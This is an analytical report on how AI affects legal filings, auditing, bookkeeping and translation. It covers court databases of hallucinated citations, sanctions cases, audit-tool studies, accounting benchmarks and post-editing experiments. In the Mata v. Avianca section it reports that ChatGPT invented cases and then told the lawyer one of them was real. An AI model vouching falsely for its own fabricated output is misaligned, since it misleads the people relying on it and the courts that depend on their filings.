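### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. Vaquill, a company that analysed the database, counted 2,184 decisions in it as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), published on 23 November, gives a total of 2,334.

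An entry in Charlotin's database is normally a decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, though Charlotin does include a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. In most entries, nobody has identified the tool, and the court has inferred AI use from the errors.

The 50 entries for 9 to 23 January 2026 suggest which errors courts notice. Forty-seven include at least one fabricated source, usually a case, while 17 include a misrepresented source and 10 a false quotation. Misrepresentation is never the only error. The tests show that AI often misdescribes real cases, so fabrications probably dominate these entries because they are easier to catch. A lawyer who cannot find a case cited by the other side knows that something is wrong, but may mistake a dubious reading of a real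 case for ordinary advocacy.

People representing themselves account for 28 of those entries, lawyers for 21 and a prosecutor for one. The split was similar in the American cases up to October 2025, with 160 from self-represented people and 114 from lawyers.

The database cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The 1,492 American decisions would be about 0.15% of a million such filings but 7.5% of 20,000. The database also misses errors that nobody noticed, those in cases that settled before a ruling, and those that a judge ignored or mentioned only in an unpublished ruling. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British list, which reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). He has warned that these may be a small fraction of the total, because many lower-court decisions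 are never published.

Counts also differ in what they include. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). Those cases involved AI-written witness statements as well as fictitious law. In one, a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement and asked for the most "tear-jerking" version.

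### Are the numbers falling?

About 90% of the 712 decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of 2025 dated from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 so far when Robert reported. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He also thinks the problem is smaller than the publicity suggests, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

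Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, the database now holds about 944 decisions from before 2026, but it held only 712 in late December 2025. That would mean he added roughly a quarter of the older decisions later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably rise too. Even if invented cases are declining, misdescribed ones could be increasing without showing up in the database, because it captures them poorly.

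### Which lawyers get caught?

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the lawyers in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Of their 129 firms and public offices, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved a version of ChatGPT. Six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved LexisNexis's, so the problem also occurred with specialist legal products.

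Small firms may make more of these errors because they have fewer people to check citations and less money for legal databases. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads and personal difficulties that leave lawyers short of time. But the figures are shares of the lawyers caught, and small practices make up much of the American profession, so the figures do not show how much more likely a small firm is to file an invented case. Similarly, ChatGPT may appear often in these cases because many lawyers use it.

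The sample included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, so these errors also occur at large firms. A few individuals appeared repeatedly, including a family lawyer whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known example was a lawsuit by a passenger who claimed that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. In 2023, his lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it supplied cases that did not exist. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it replied that it was. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases.

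The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. When the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies, they filed text that ChatGPT had generated. American federal rules require a lawyer who signs a filing to make sure its arguments rest on existing law or a reasonable case for changing it. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

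The researcher had used the tool to check its own answers, and whoever signed the filing did not check it independently. The judge criticised the lawyers mainly for abandoning their duty to check and then standing by the cases after the court and their opponents had questioned them. He did not object to the use of AI as such.

### Ayinde in the English High Court

In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against the London borough of Haringey. The council's lawyers asked for copies, but the law centre that had instructed the barrister did not supply them and described the mistakes as cosmetic. The barrister denied using AI tools to find the cases. In June 2025 the High Court rejected her explanation and concluded that she had either used AI or deliberately included false citations.

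The barrister had not verified the cases, and the law centre did not investigate even after the other side identified the problem. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

The High Court considered *Ayinde* together with *Al-Haroun*, a claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client in *Al-Haroun* had done the research with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Solicitors normally check a junior colleague's research, and this one had even more reason to check a client's. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings.

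### A firm with an AI policy

Training and a written policy do not ensure that anybody reads the cited cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American firm that had an AI policy and trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee filed a document containing quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

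The cases existed, so this filing could have passed a database search meant only to catch invented ones. The correction should have prompted the lawyer to read the decisions again. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

Another correction also went wrong. Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases in 2026 and filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. Deleting only the citations an opponent has identified leaves any others in place, and a lawyer who has found one invented case has good reason to doubt the whole document.

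### The English prosecutor's invented case

In the most recent English example, widely reported in November 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided on 21 April to continue prosecuting a child. Her written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 judgment called *R v J*. The area's Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the CPS disclosed the record only on 7 October, after which the child's lawyers discovered that *R v J* did not exist.

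The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that the principles she had taken from *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome, because the principles they had to consider were not wrong in law. The court did not establish where the citation came from, but the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

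A second prosecutor had given approval without exposing the invented case. The citation then stayed for more than five months in an internal file, where no opponent could check it. It might have remained there if the child's lawyers had not challenged the decision in court.

If the Guardian is right, the case also shows a gap in rules that cover only deliberate use of AI. The CPS says that it does not use AI to make legal decisions and that people must check AI output, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026) in the Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес. A prosecutor can follow the first rule and still copy an AI answer from the top of a search results page. A requirement to open every cited judgment in a reliable legal database would catch the error wherever it came from. The CPS has since reminded its staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources. It had already admitted that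 a lawyer cited hallucinated cases in an extradition appeal earlier in the year.

### How courts respond

Judges often go easier on people without lawyers. In the 50 database entries from January 2026, 16 of the 28 self-represented people received only a warning, compared with 4 of the 21 lawyers. Some of the lawyers' cases were still unresolved, so the gap may change. Several people without lawyers faced more than a warning, including one who had to pay $500 and another whose claim a magistrate recommended dismissing permanently.

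Financial penalties for lawyers vary widely. A Florida federal court ordered one to pay $7,000 in costs and to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience. An Oregon federal court ordered another to pay more than $100,000 in early 2026, according to heise's *AI hallucinations in court*. Courts issue such orders partly because opposing lawyers waste time searching for cases that don't exist.

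Courts can also remove a lawyer from the case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who relied on fictitious and inaccurate citations in three Massachusetts filings. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the opponents' costs. Other judges have struck out filings or referred lawyers to their licensing body. In England, the *Ayinde* judgment lists possible responses ranging from public criticism to contempt proceedings and, in the most serious cases, referral to the police.

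Clients may suffer for mistakes they could not have prevented. An Israeli court dismissed a claim after a lawyer cited a fabricated case, and another refused to award costs to the winning side. Negligence law determines whether the client can recover the loss from the lawyer.

When several lawyers work on a filing, courts divide the blame in different ways. In *Mata*, the court held both the lawyer who did the research and the one who signed responsible. The AI subcommittee chair had to pay alone. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, K&L Gates, who put its contents into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the research, and about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. The court-appointed official handling the dispute ordered the firms, but not the individual lawyers, to pay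 about $31,000.

Courts also consider whether relying on the source was reasonable. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer cited a non-existent Wisconsin case that had come from Bloomberg Law, an established legal research service. The court refused to impose sanctions because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest. Lawyers therefore have more room for honest mistakes with professional databases than with chatbots, but looking up the cited judgment would have revealed the problem with either.

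## What has been measured in auditing and accounting?

Researchers know less about errors in auditing than in radiology or law, because a false entry that the auditor misses may never be found. Invented court cases are found largely because the other side's lawyers look them up, whereas nobody has that job in an audit. The large firms are building AI into audits worldwide, but they have published more about the size of their systems than about the results. The best productivity figures come from bookkeeping, in which accountants prepare a company's records, and may not apply to auditing, in which an outside firm checks them.

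### What an auditor promises

A company's directors prepare its annual accounts, and an independent firm audits them, mainly for shareholders and lenders. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. For a company with a profit of £100 million before tax, an auditor might set that threshold at about £5 million. The opinion provides reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

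Auditors cannot promise to find every error, partly because they examine only a sample of the transactions. Sampling works well when errors are common. If 5% of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if an employee has hidden 50 false entries among a million, the same sample has only a 0.3% chance of including any. Auditors therefore also pick out large or odd entries, and many apply fixed rules to the whole ledger to find, for example, entries posted at a weekend.

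Risk-scoring software also covers the whole ledger, but it can pick up unusual combinations that nobody wrote a rule for. The auditor then spends less time choosing entries and more time dealing with those the software flags.

### The cost of testing every entry

Suppose the software scores one million ledger entries and flags 0.5% of them, or 5,000. Following these up at ten minutes each would take one person 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work. If the ledger contains 50 false entries and the software flags 40 of them, the auditors will examine 124 genuine entries for each false one they find.

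A firm can check fewer entries by following up only the 500 highest scores, but it then misses any false entry that scored lower. The auditor again examines only a small part of the ledger, although it is a better-chosen part if false entries tend to score higher. Auditors also can't find a debt that the company never recorded by scoring the entries in its ledger.

*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) measured this burden on 5,000 simulated entries, 50 of them anomalies. It compared the fixed rules that auditors commonly use, six language models, and Isolation Forest, a statistical method that looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest. The table shows two of the six language models.

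| Method | Anomalies found, of 50 | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the counts. The paper reports a precision of 0.53 for the rules, which is the average of their precision for anomalies (5%) and for normal entries (100%). Only 5% of the flags were right, not half as the average might suggest. At the same rates, the rules would produce about 190,000 false alarms in a ledger of a million entries, and Mistral 8B would produce about 2,400.

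Three of the six language models that Kadir and colleagues tested raised more false alarms than Isolation Forest, an older method, although the paper concludes that language models consistently outperform the older methods. When the researchers moved to 5,000 entries from a real ledger, Mistral 8B's false alarms rose from 12 to 468, while Google's Gemma 7B did best with 32. Gemma's result depended heavily on Isolation Forest's verdict, which the researchers had included in its instructions. Without that verdict and with everything else the same, Gemma raised 1,973 false alarms.

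In the test on the real ledger, nobody knew which entries were wrong, so the researchers used the fixed rules as the answer key. The test measures how well a model reproduces those rules, whose flags were wrong 19 times out of 20 on the simulated data. If a model found a real fraud that the rules had missed, the test would count it as an error.

### What the large firms have deployed

In April 2026, EY announced that it was adding AI agents to EY Canvas, the software its auditors use (EY, 2026). EY says that 130,000 staff use Canvas on 160,000 audits in more than 150 countries and territories, and that the software processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year.

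That is an average of almost nine million lines per audit. If EY flagged 0.5% of them, it would have seven billion flags a year. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them would take each of the 130,000 staff about 1,800 hours, roughly a full working year. Any firm that scores ledgers on this scale has to flag a far smaller share, group similar entries together or leave most flags unreviewed.

The 1.4 trillion lines are the volume of the whole platform. The agents have a more modest role, which the journalist Christopher Alkan described in August 2026 in a magazine of the accountancy body ACCA. They help assign tasks, raise review notes, start client requests and answer questions with references to sources. EY planned to add, later that year, agents that gather evidence and prepare working papers, and it expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028.

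Its main competitors describe similar plans. KPMG has built agents into its audit platform, Clara, and says it is moving towards analysing all of a client's data instead of samples. Deloitte launched an agent platform called Zora in 2025, and its Dutch firm has introduced another tool, Headstart, which is intended to support virtually all its statutory audits. PwC says its process for auditing 2026 accounts will integrate AI from start to finish. These statements show that the firms have moved beyond pilots, but they include no figures for hours saved, misstatements found or errors made by the agents.

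Smaller firms mostly buy their tools. Journal of Accountancy's *How AI is transforming the audit* describes how Citrin Cooperman, a New York firm, expects agents to check a client's cash soon. One agent would copy the balance from the ledger into a working paper, and another would send a confirmation form to the bank. A third would compare the bank's reply with the working paper and alert a person if the two differed. This is a good use for agents because the bank supplies independent evidence. Auditors have no such definite evidence when they judge whether a customer will ever pay an old bill.

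### Audit firms' AI staff and restatements

The main statistical evidence that AI improves audits comes from 2010 to 2019, before generative AI. Researchers used more than 310,000 employee profiles to estimate what share of the staff at each of the 36 largest American audit firms were AI specialists. They also counted how often the firms' clients had to restate their accounts, which means correcting accounts they had already published.

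When a firm's share of AI specialists rose by one standard deviation over three years (a fairly large increase for the sample), its clients were 5.0% less likely to restate their accounts and 1.4% less likely to make a material restatement. The effect was stronger in the later years, and it came from the audit firm's AI staff, not the client's. It was much weaker when the researchers counted AI staff in the local office instead of the whole firm. This fits their interviews with 17 audit partners, who said that firms choose and build their AI tools centrally.

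The same increase in AI staff was associated with 2.1% lower audit fees after three years and 7.1% fewer accounting employees after four years. Almost all of the drop in employees was among junior staff.

Counting AI specialists measures AI use only indirectly, since it does not show which tools auditors used or on which clients. Firms that hired these specialists may also have improved in other ways. Hiring software engineers and data analysts did not have the same effect, which partly rules this out, but better management or a decision to drop risky clients could still have contributed. The AI of those years was mostly machine learning that looked for anomalies, so the results cannot show whether agents that draft working papers improve audits.

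A later paper, *Client AI Adoption and Auditing* by Park, Wu and colleagues, uses American companies' annual reports to measure how far the companies, rather than their auditors, have adopted AI, and examines how the auditors' fees and results respond. There seems to be no study of restatements that covers auditors' use of generative tools.

### Why audit errors are hard to count

Restatements are a poor guide for judging a new tool because they are rare and often come years after the audit, by which time firms would have replaced the software. If a tool substantially reduced the share of companies that eventually restate their accounts, from 5% to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 audits with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it reduced restatements by only a twentieth, to 4.75%, they would need more than 100,000 in each group.

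The count of restatements also leaves out misstatements that nobody discovers. It can rise when auditing improves, because an auditor with better tools may find mistakes in last year's accounts and force a restatement.

Regulators' inspections give quicker results, but they cover few files. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, inspected 14 audits by BDO in its 2025 round and found that half needed no more than limited improvements, according to Ciferi. A single audit changes that share by seven percentage points. Inspectors judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence and challenged the client, so an audit can fail even if the accounts are correct, or pass even if they contain a well-hidden fraud.

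Audit inspection scores have been rising, but changes other than AI could explain the improvement. Linklaters' *The FRC publishes its annual review of audit quality 2025* reports that five of the six largest British firms had good results in at least 90% of inspected audits. The FRC pointed to investment in culture, leadership and controls. EY's inspection results in the United States also improved, and the firm credited a $1 billion investment that included AI. But Bloomberg Law's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* reports that EY had also dropped some audit clients, given difficult accounting questions to central teams and moved more than two-thirds of the work to before the client's year-end. An EY executive expected the AI tools introduced in 2026 to affect only future inspections.

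### The firms do not measure the effect on quality

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of Britain's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. Mostly, they counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with a target. Audit firms are better placed than anyone else to find out whether their tools work, because they know which teams used a tool, how long each audit took and what reviewers later found wrong with the audit.

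All six did test tools before releasing them. They might, for example, feed in data and compare the output with the expected result. Such a test shows that a program does what its designers intended, but not whether auditors who receive 5,000 flags examine them properly or catch more misstatements than they would have without the tool.

The FRC collected its evidence in 2024, and its review covers all automated audit tools, including ordinary data analysis. Some firms were then using machine learning on complete sets of journal entries, while generative AI was limited to assistants such as chatbots. The firms said they wanted to develop their monitoring, so it may have improved. But since then they have started giving AI agents parts of the audit itself, and without a record of earlier quality, it will be hard to tell what difference the agents made.

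In the absence of measurements, Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) reports opinions from a survey, in which half of finance executives said AI had improved the quality of their latest audit. Those audits covered 2024 accounts, so they predate the agents. Finance executives are also odd judges of audit quality, because auditors check the executives' work. They can tell whether an audit was quick and its questions sensible, but they can't see what the auditor missed, and an executive who was hiding something would be satisfied with an audit that didn't find it.

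### Choi and Xie's bookkeeping study

Bookkeeping is easier to study because it leaves a record of who did what and when. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025, and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. A company that sells AI accounting software supplied the transaction data. Choi and Xie explain in *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, an outline of the project, that the company's program classifies transactions, reconciles accounts and records accruals, which are costs or income that belong to a month although the money moves later. Murray (2025) notes in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that AI had left auditing largely untouched.

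The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes the main results at length from the working paper:

| Result | Comparison |
|---|---|
| 55% more clients served per week | AI users and non-users |
| 8.5 percentage points less of their time spent on data entry | Extensive AI users and other accountants |
| Books closed 7.5 days sooner each month | AI users and non-users |
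| 12% more accounts used to classify transactions | Firms whose accountants use AI and other firms |

The vendor introduced its software at different firms at different times, and Choi and Xie planned to use this staggered rollout to estimate its effect. That would be stronger evidence, because each firm could be compared with itself. However, they present the headline figures as differences between users and non-users, or as links with AI use, so it is safest not to read any of them as an effect of the rollout. The firms chose to use AI, as Choi and Xie acknowledge in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the study's registration, and a well-organised firm might both adopt new software early and close its books quickly.

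The survey has its own selection problem, since nearly all the accountants in it were already customers of the vendor. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that about 10% of them used AI in their daily work and another 10% had never tried it. Comparing those two groups would involve only about 28 people in each.

### What the four figures mean

The 55% figure, which headlines quoted most, is easy to misread. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) points out that AI users worked for more clients in a given week but did not have significantly more clients overall. An accountant with 30 clients who works for 20 of them each week without AI, and all 30 with it, would show a 50% increase without gaining a client. Clients may still benefit from hearing from their accountant more often, but a firm could not use the figure to predict its growth.

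AI users also logged 21% more billable hours, according to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*. If both figures apply to the same people, they spent about 22% less billable time per week on each client. The rest of the 55% increase in clients came from working more billable hours. The software may have made those extra hours possible, but busier accountants may have been working them anyway.

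In the second result, the time accountants saved on routine work was 8.5% of their whole working week, or about three and a half hours out of 40. They spent more time talking to clients and checking quality instead. Press accounts often describe the result as 8.5% less time on routine work, but for someone who spends 15 hours a week on data entry, that would be little more than an hour.

Closing the books means completing a month's records so that the owner can see how the business did. This took an average of about three weeks after the end of the month, so finishing 7.5 days sooner cuts the time by roughly a third. Seeing the results a week earlier is useful for a small business short of cash.

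The 12% is weaker evidence of quality than the phrase "more detailed reports" suggests. It measures how many separate accounts a firm uses to classify its transactions. Splitting payroll into salaries, bonuses and benefits makes the records more informative if each payment is in the right account, but the number of accounts would rise just as much if a program recorded some bonuses as benefits.

Some accountants probably let such errors through. The software attaches a confidence score to each suggestion, and experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. Less experienced ones sometimes accepted suggestions that the software had marked as uncertain. Experienced accountants also used AI more for classifying transactions and less for accruals, which require more judgement.

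The best evidence on accuracy is a small pilot experiment in which Choi and Xie assigned AI assistance at random. Participants with AI classified transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. The registered plan was for 50 accountants with AI and 50 without. A full experiment would avoid the problem of firms choosing for themselves whether to use AI, but it would still test short tasks rather than a year of work on a client's books.

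### Faster tasks without much more output

A year-long study of Beever and Struthers, a mid-tier British firm, suggests that doing tasks faster does not always mean getting more done. ICAS (2026), the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, commissioned the study, which included more than 200 survey responses and 50 interviews. Of the survey respondents, 74% said generative AI made their tasks faster, but only 22% said it had substantially increased the amount they got done.

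The tasks they used it for may explain the gap. The most common were writing emails and editing text (53%) and summarising meetings or documents (46%). Halving the time for an email saves a few minutes, and some of that is spent checking the draft. Most (72%) also worried about errors. These are opinions from one firm, and nobody timed the work.

### AI doing the accounts alone

Benchmarks give some idea of how much checking the software needs. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end accounting tasks from ten invented companies. Mercor, an AI evaluation company, and Ramp, which makes accounting software, built the benchmark. A typical task requires the model to find about seven files among the company's records, identify a contradiction between two of them, and correct the accounts. Experienced accountants wrote the tasks, planted the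 contradictions and listed an average of 14 criteria for each correct answer. Each model attempted every task eight times.

| Measure | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, on average | Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% |
| Tasks fully correct at least once in eight tries | Muse Spark 1.1 | 21.5% |
| Tasks fully correct in all eight tries | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.6% |

The last two rows matter most to anyone who wants to rely on the output. Muse Spark could complete about 34 of the tasks, but not every time, and a user who runs a task once can't tell whether that attempt succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol was fully correct every time on only about four tasks. The models did worst on accruals and supporting schedules, the kind of work experienced accountants in Choi and Xie's study were less inclined to hand over.

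Earlier exam results were much better. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting and auditing exams when its instructions included ten worked examples. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, whereas in these tasks they have to be found in a folder with files that contradict one another.

The results are from July 2026, and newer versions of the leading models have come out since. The tasks probably require better models. The researchers examined poor attempts by the top three models and traced 59% to 79% of the failures to faulty reasoning, and only about a quarter to missing information or ignored instructions. Running the models in software designed to resemble a real accounting product raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points.

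## How much does AI speed up translation, and which errors remain?

Translators were correcting machine drafts well before lawyers or accountants had generative AI, and translation software often records how long each text takes. Correcting a draft (post-editing) usually takes less time than translating from scratch. The average time saving was 31% in a randomised experiment and about 40% in one agency's records, but there was no saving in some languages. Error rates also vary widely by language. In a test on hospital instructions, 7% of machine-translated passages in Spanish contained an error that could affect a patient's care, compared with 92% in Somali.

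### From machine draft to finished text

Translation software splits a document into segments, usually single sentences. It first searches a translation memory, a store of earlier human translations. An exact match provides a finished translation, while a fuzzy match provides the translation of a similar sentence for the translator to adapt. A machine translation program drafts the rest. For years this program was usually a neural machine translation model, trained only to translate, but agencies now also use large language models.

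The translator post-edits each segment, and at many agencies a second linguist then revises the result. This second check can be weaker than it looks. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) describes an experiment with professional translators and reviewers working from English into Czech. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, reviewers did not change raw machine output much more than text a translator had already corrected, according to Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*. Aleš Tamchyna, one of the researchers, suspects that the reviewers assumed the text was already correct.

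### How annotators score a translation

To measure quality, an annotator marks each stretch of text that contains an error (an error span) and gives it a type and a severity. Common types are accuracy, terminology, fluency and style. A minor error is a small flaw, a major one obscures the meaning, and a critical one could do harm. Each error gets penalty points based on its severity, and the score is the total divided by the length of the text.

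Suppose a minor error costs 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25, and the score is 100 minus the points per 100 words. Three translators produce versions of the same 500-word hospital leaflet:

| Version | Errors | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 clumsy phrases (minor) | 10 | 98 |
| Second | 1 wrong clinic name (major), 5 clumsy phrases | 10 | 98 |
| Third | "Stop taking the tablets" becomes "keep taking the tablets" (critical) | 25 | 95 |

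The third version is the only dangerous one, and it still scores 95. If the leaflet were part of a 10,000-word batch with no other errors, the batch would score 99.75. A hospital would do better to reject any text with a critical error, whatever its score.

Some studies use a variant in which the annotator marks the errors and then gives the segment an overall score from 0 to 100. Others use automatic metrics, many of which compare the wording with that of a human translation. These metrics are practical to run on thousands of segments but, as with radiology reports, similar wording does not guarantee the same meaning.

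### How much time does post-editing save?

Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022), in *DivEMT*, compared six languages under the same conditions. Eighteen professionals translated short English texts from scratch or corrected drafts from Google Translate or mBART-50, an open-source model. Post-editing was faster in every language, but by very different amounts:

| Increase in words per minute | Google Translate | mBART-50 |
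|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 119% | 61% |
| Italian | 96% | 95% |
| Arabic | 84% | 10% |
| Ukrainian | 71% | 14% |
| Turkish | 34% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 32% | 23% |

Each language had only three translators, so some of these differences may reflect the individual translators more than the language. The researchers also did not assess the quality of the finished translations, so they could not rule out that some translators saved time by leaving errors in.

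The gain for one language can also vary between studies. Italian did very well in that experiment, but *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that, for German banking and finance texts, post-editing raised speed by only 9% into Italian, compared with 60% into French. The study compared post-editing with translation using a translation memory, which already saves some of the work.

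In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) ran a larger experiment to test whether better models make translators faster. He randomly assigned 300 professionals, working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, to one of 13 language models or to no AI. Those with a model took just under seven minutes per text, compared with ten for those without. Their average grade was 4.71 out of 7, compared with 4.51 without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

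Among translators who had a model, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it cut the time by another 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points. The larger models were also mostly newer, so better training methods probably account for part of the improvement. The time saved must level off eventually, because a translator who checks the draft properly still has to read both texts.

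Translators who were slow on a first task without AI gained about four times as much from larger models as those who were fast. Merali calls the slow group "low-skill", though they may just have been more careful. The texts were short, and the translators came from the online marketplaces Freelancer and Fiverr, so the result may not apply to a specialist translating a 200-page contract.

The study *Machine translation for language access in government settings* examined work closer to specialist translation. Twenty-seven professionals translated, post-edited or evaluated government legal documents from English into Spanish. Post-editing machine drafts took significantly less time than translating from scratch, and the quality was similar. GPT-4's drafts scored higher than those from DeepL and Google Translate. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models would probably produce better drafts.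 Spanish is also among the easiest languages for these models.

### What an agency's records show

Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed 90 million words that 879 linguists translated for the agency TranslateMedia between January 2019 and June 2021. Post-editing was 66% faster than human translation on average, which is about 40% less time per word. It was 130% faster from English into French but 7% slower from English into Swedish, based on more than a million post-edited words for Swedish.

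The agency chose post-editing for texts that seemed to suit it, often repetitive and well-structured ones, so some of the 66% may be due to easier texts. Revisers also worked 38% faster on post-edited texts, although the agency asked for the same quality. It is unclear from the records whether the texts were easier, the translations were better, or revisers took less care over work they regarded as inferior.

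Post-editing into Polish was 18% faster on average than translating from scratch, but this depended on the 11% of jobs with extremely high speeds. In the other 89%, post-editing was on average 4% slower, so an agency that planned its Polish deadlines around the 18% figure would often miss them. One job ran at 9,721 words an hour. Terribile concludes that this must be a recording error, because it is close to the fastest anyone could read both texts and the post-editor had also made changes.

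### Why the amount of editing is a poor guide to time

Agencies often measure post-editing by edit distance, the share of characters the translator changed, and some use it to set pay. Terribile found only a moderate link between edit distance and speed. Of two post-editing jobs picked at random, the one with more changes to the machine's output would be slower about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. Including changes to translation-memory matches lowers this to about 60%.

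Much of a translator's work leaves no trace in the text. A translator can spend five minutes checking a drug name and change nothing, but retype an awkward sentence in ten seconds. The timing software also deleted pauses longer than two minutes, so the recorded times leave out much of the research.

### Does highlighting likely errors help?

Two experiments found no general gain in speed when software pointed out errors to translators. A gain would be expected if translators spent most of their time looking for errors.

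In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professionals corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights. Others saw possible errors highlighted, based on a program trained to detect errors, the translation model's own uncertainty, or changes made by at least two of three earlier translators. No type of highlight made translators consistently faster, not even the one based on earlier translators' changes, which the researchers included as a best case. Compared with their own later work without highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower on medical texts, by up to half, but the same proportion were faster on social media posts. This may be because translators stop to check highlighted medical terms but can fix highlighted slang quickly.

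Highlights also led Italian translators to change more than twice as much text as those who did not see them, but led Dutch translators to change about a third less.

In the second experiment, *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) gave eight English–Dutch professionals four versions of the task: no help, two kinds of highlight, and highlights with suggested corrections. Average speed and final quality hardly differed among the four. The translators accepted about half of the suggestions, and six of the eight thought the suggestions had made them faster, although the timings showed no average gain.

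Highlights did help translators correct the serious errors that both groups of researchers had planted in the drafts. In QE4PE, translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors. In the Dutch experiment, translators corrected 62.5% of them without help and about 90% with highlights alone. (The counts printed beside these percentages do not match them, but the percentages fit the design, in which they would correspond to 20 of 32 errors without help and 29 of 32 with highlights.) The average quality score did not rise, so here too the average did not show a change in the errors that matter most.

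The 90% figure is too optimistic for everyday use, however, because the better of the two programs flagged only 11 of the 16 planted errors, and the researchers highlighted the rest by hand. If translators fixed 90% of the flagged errors and 62.5% of the others, they would fix about 82% in total. The true figure could be lower if highlights make translators pay less attention to the rest of the text.

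Highlighting possible errors saves translators little time because they cannot rely on it. If a program misses five of 16 serious errors, the translator must still read everything, and dismissing false highlights takes more time. Still, a hospital or court may care more about catching an instruction whose meaning was reversed than about finishing sooner.

### AI that corrects the draft first

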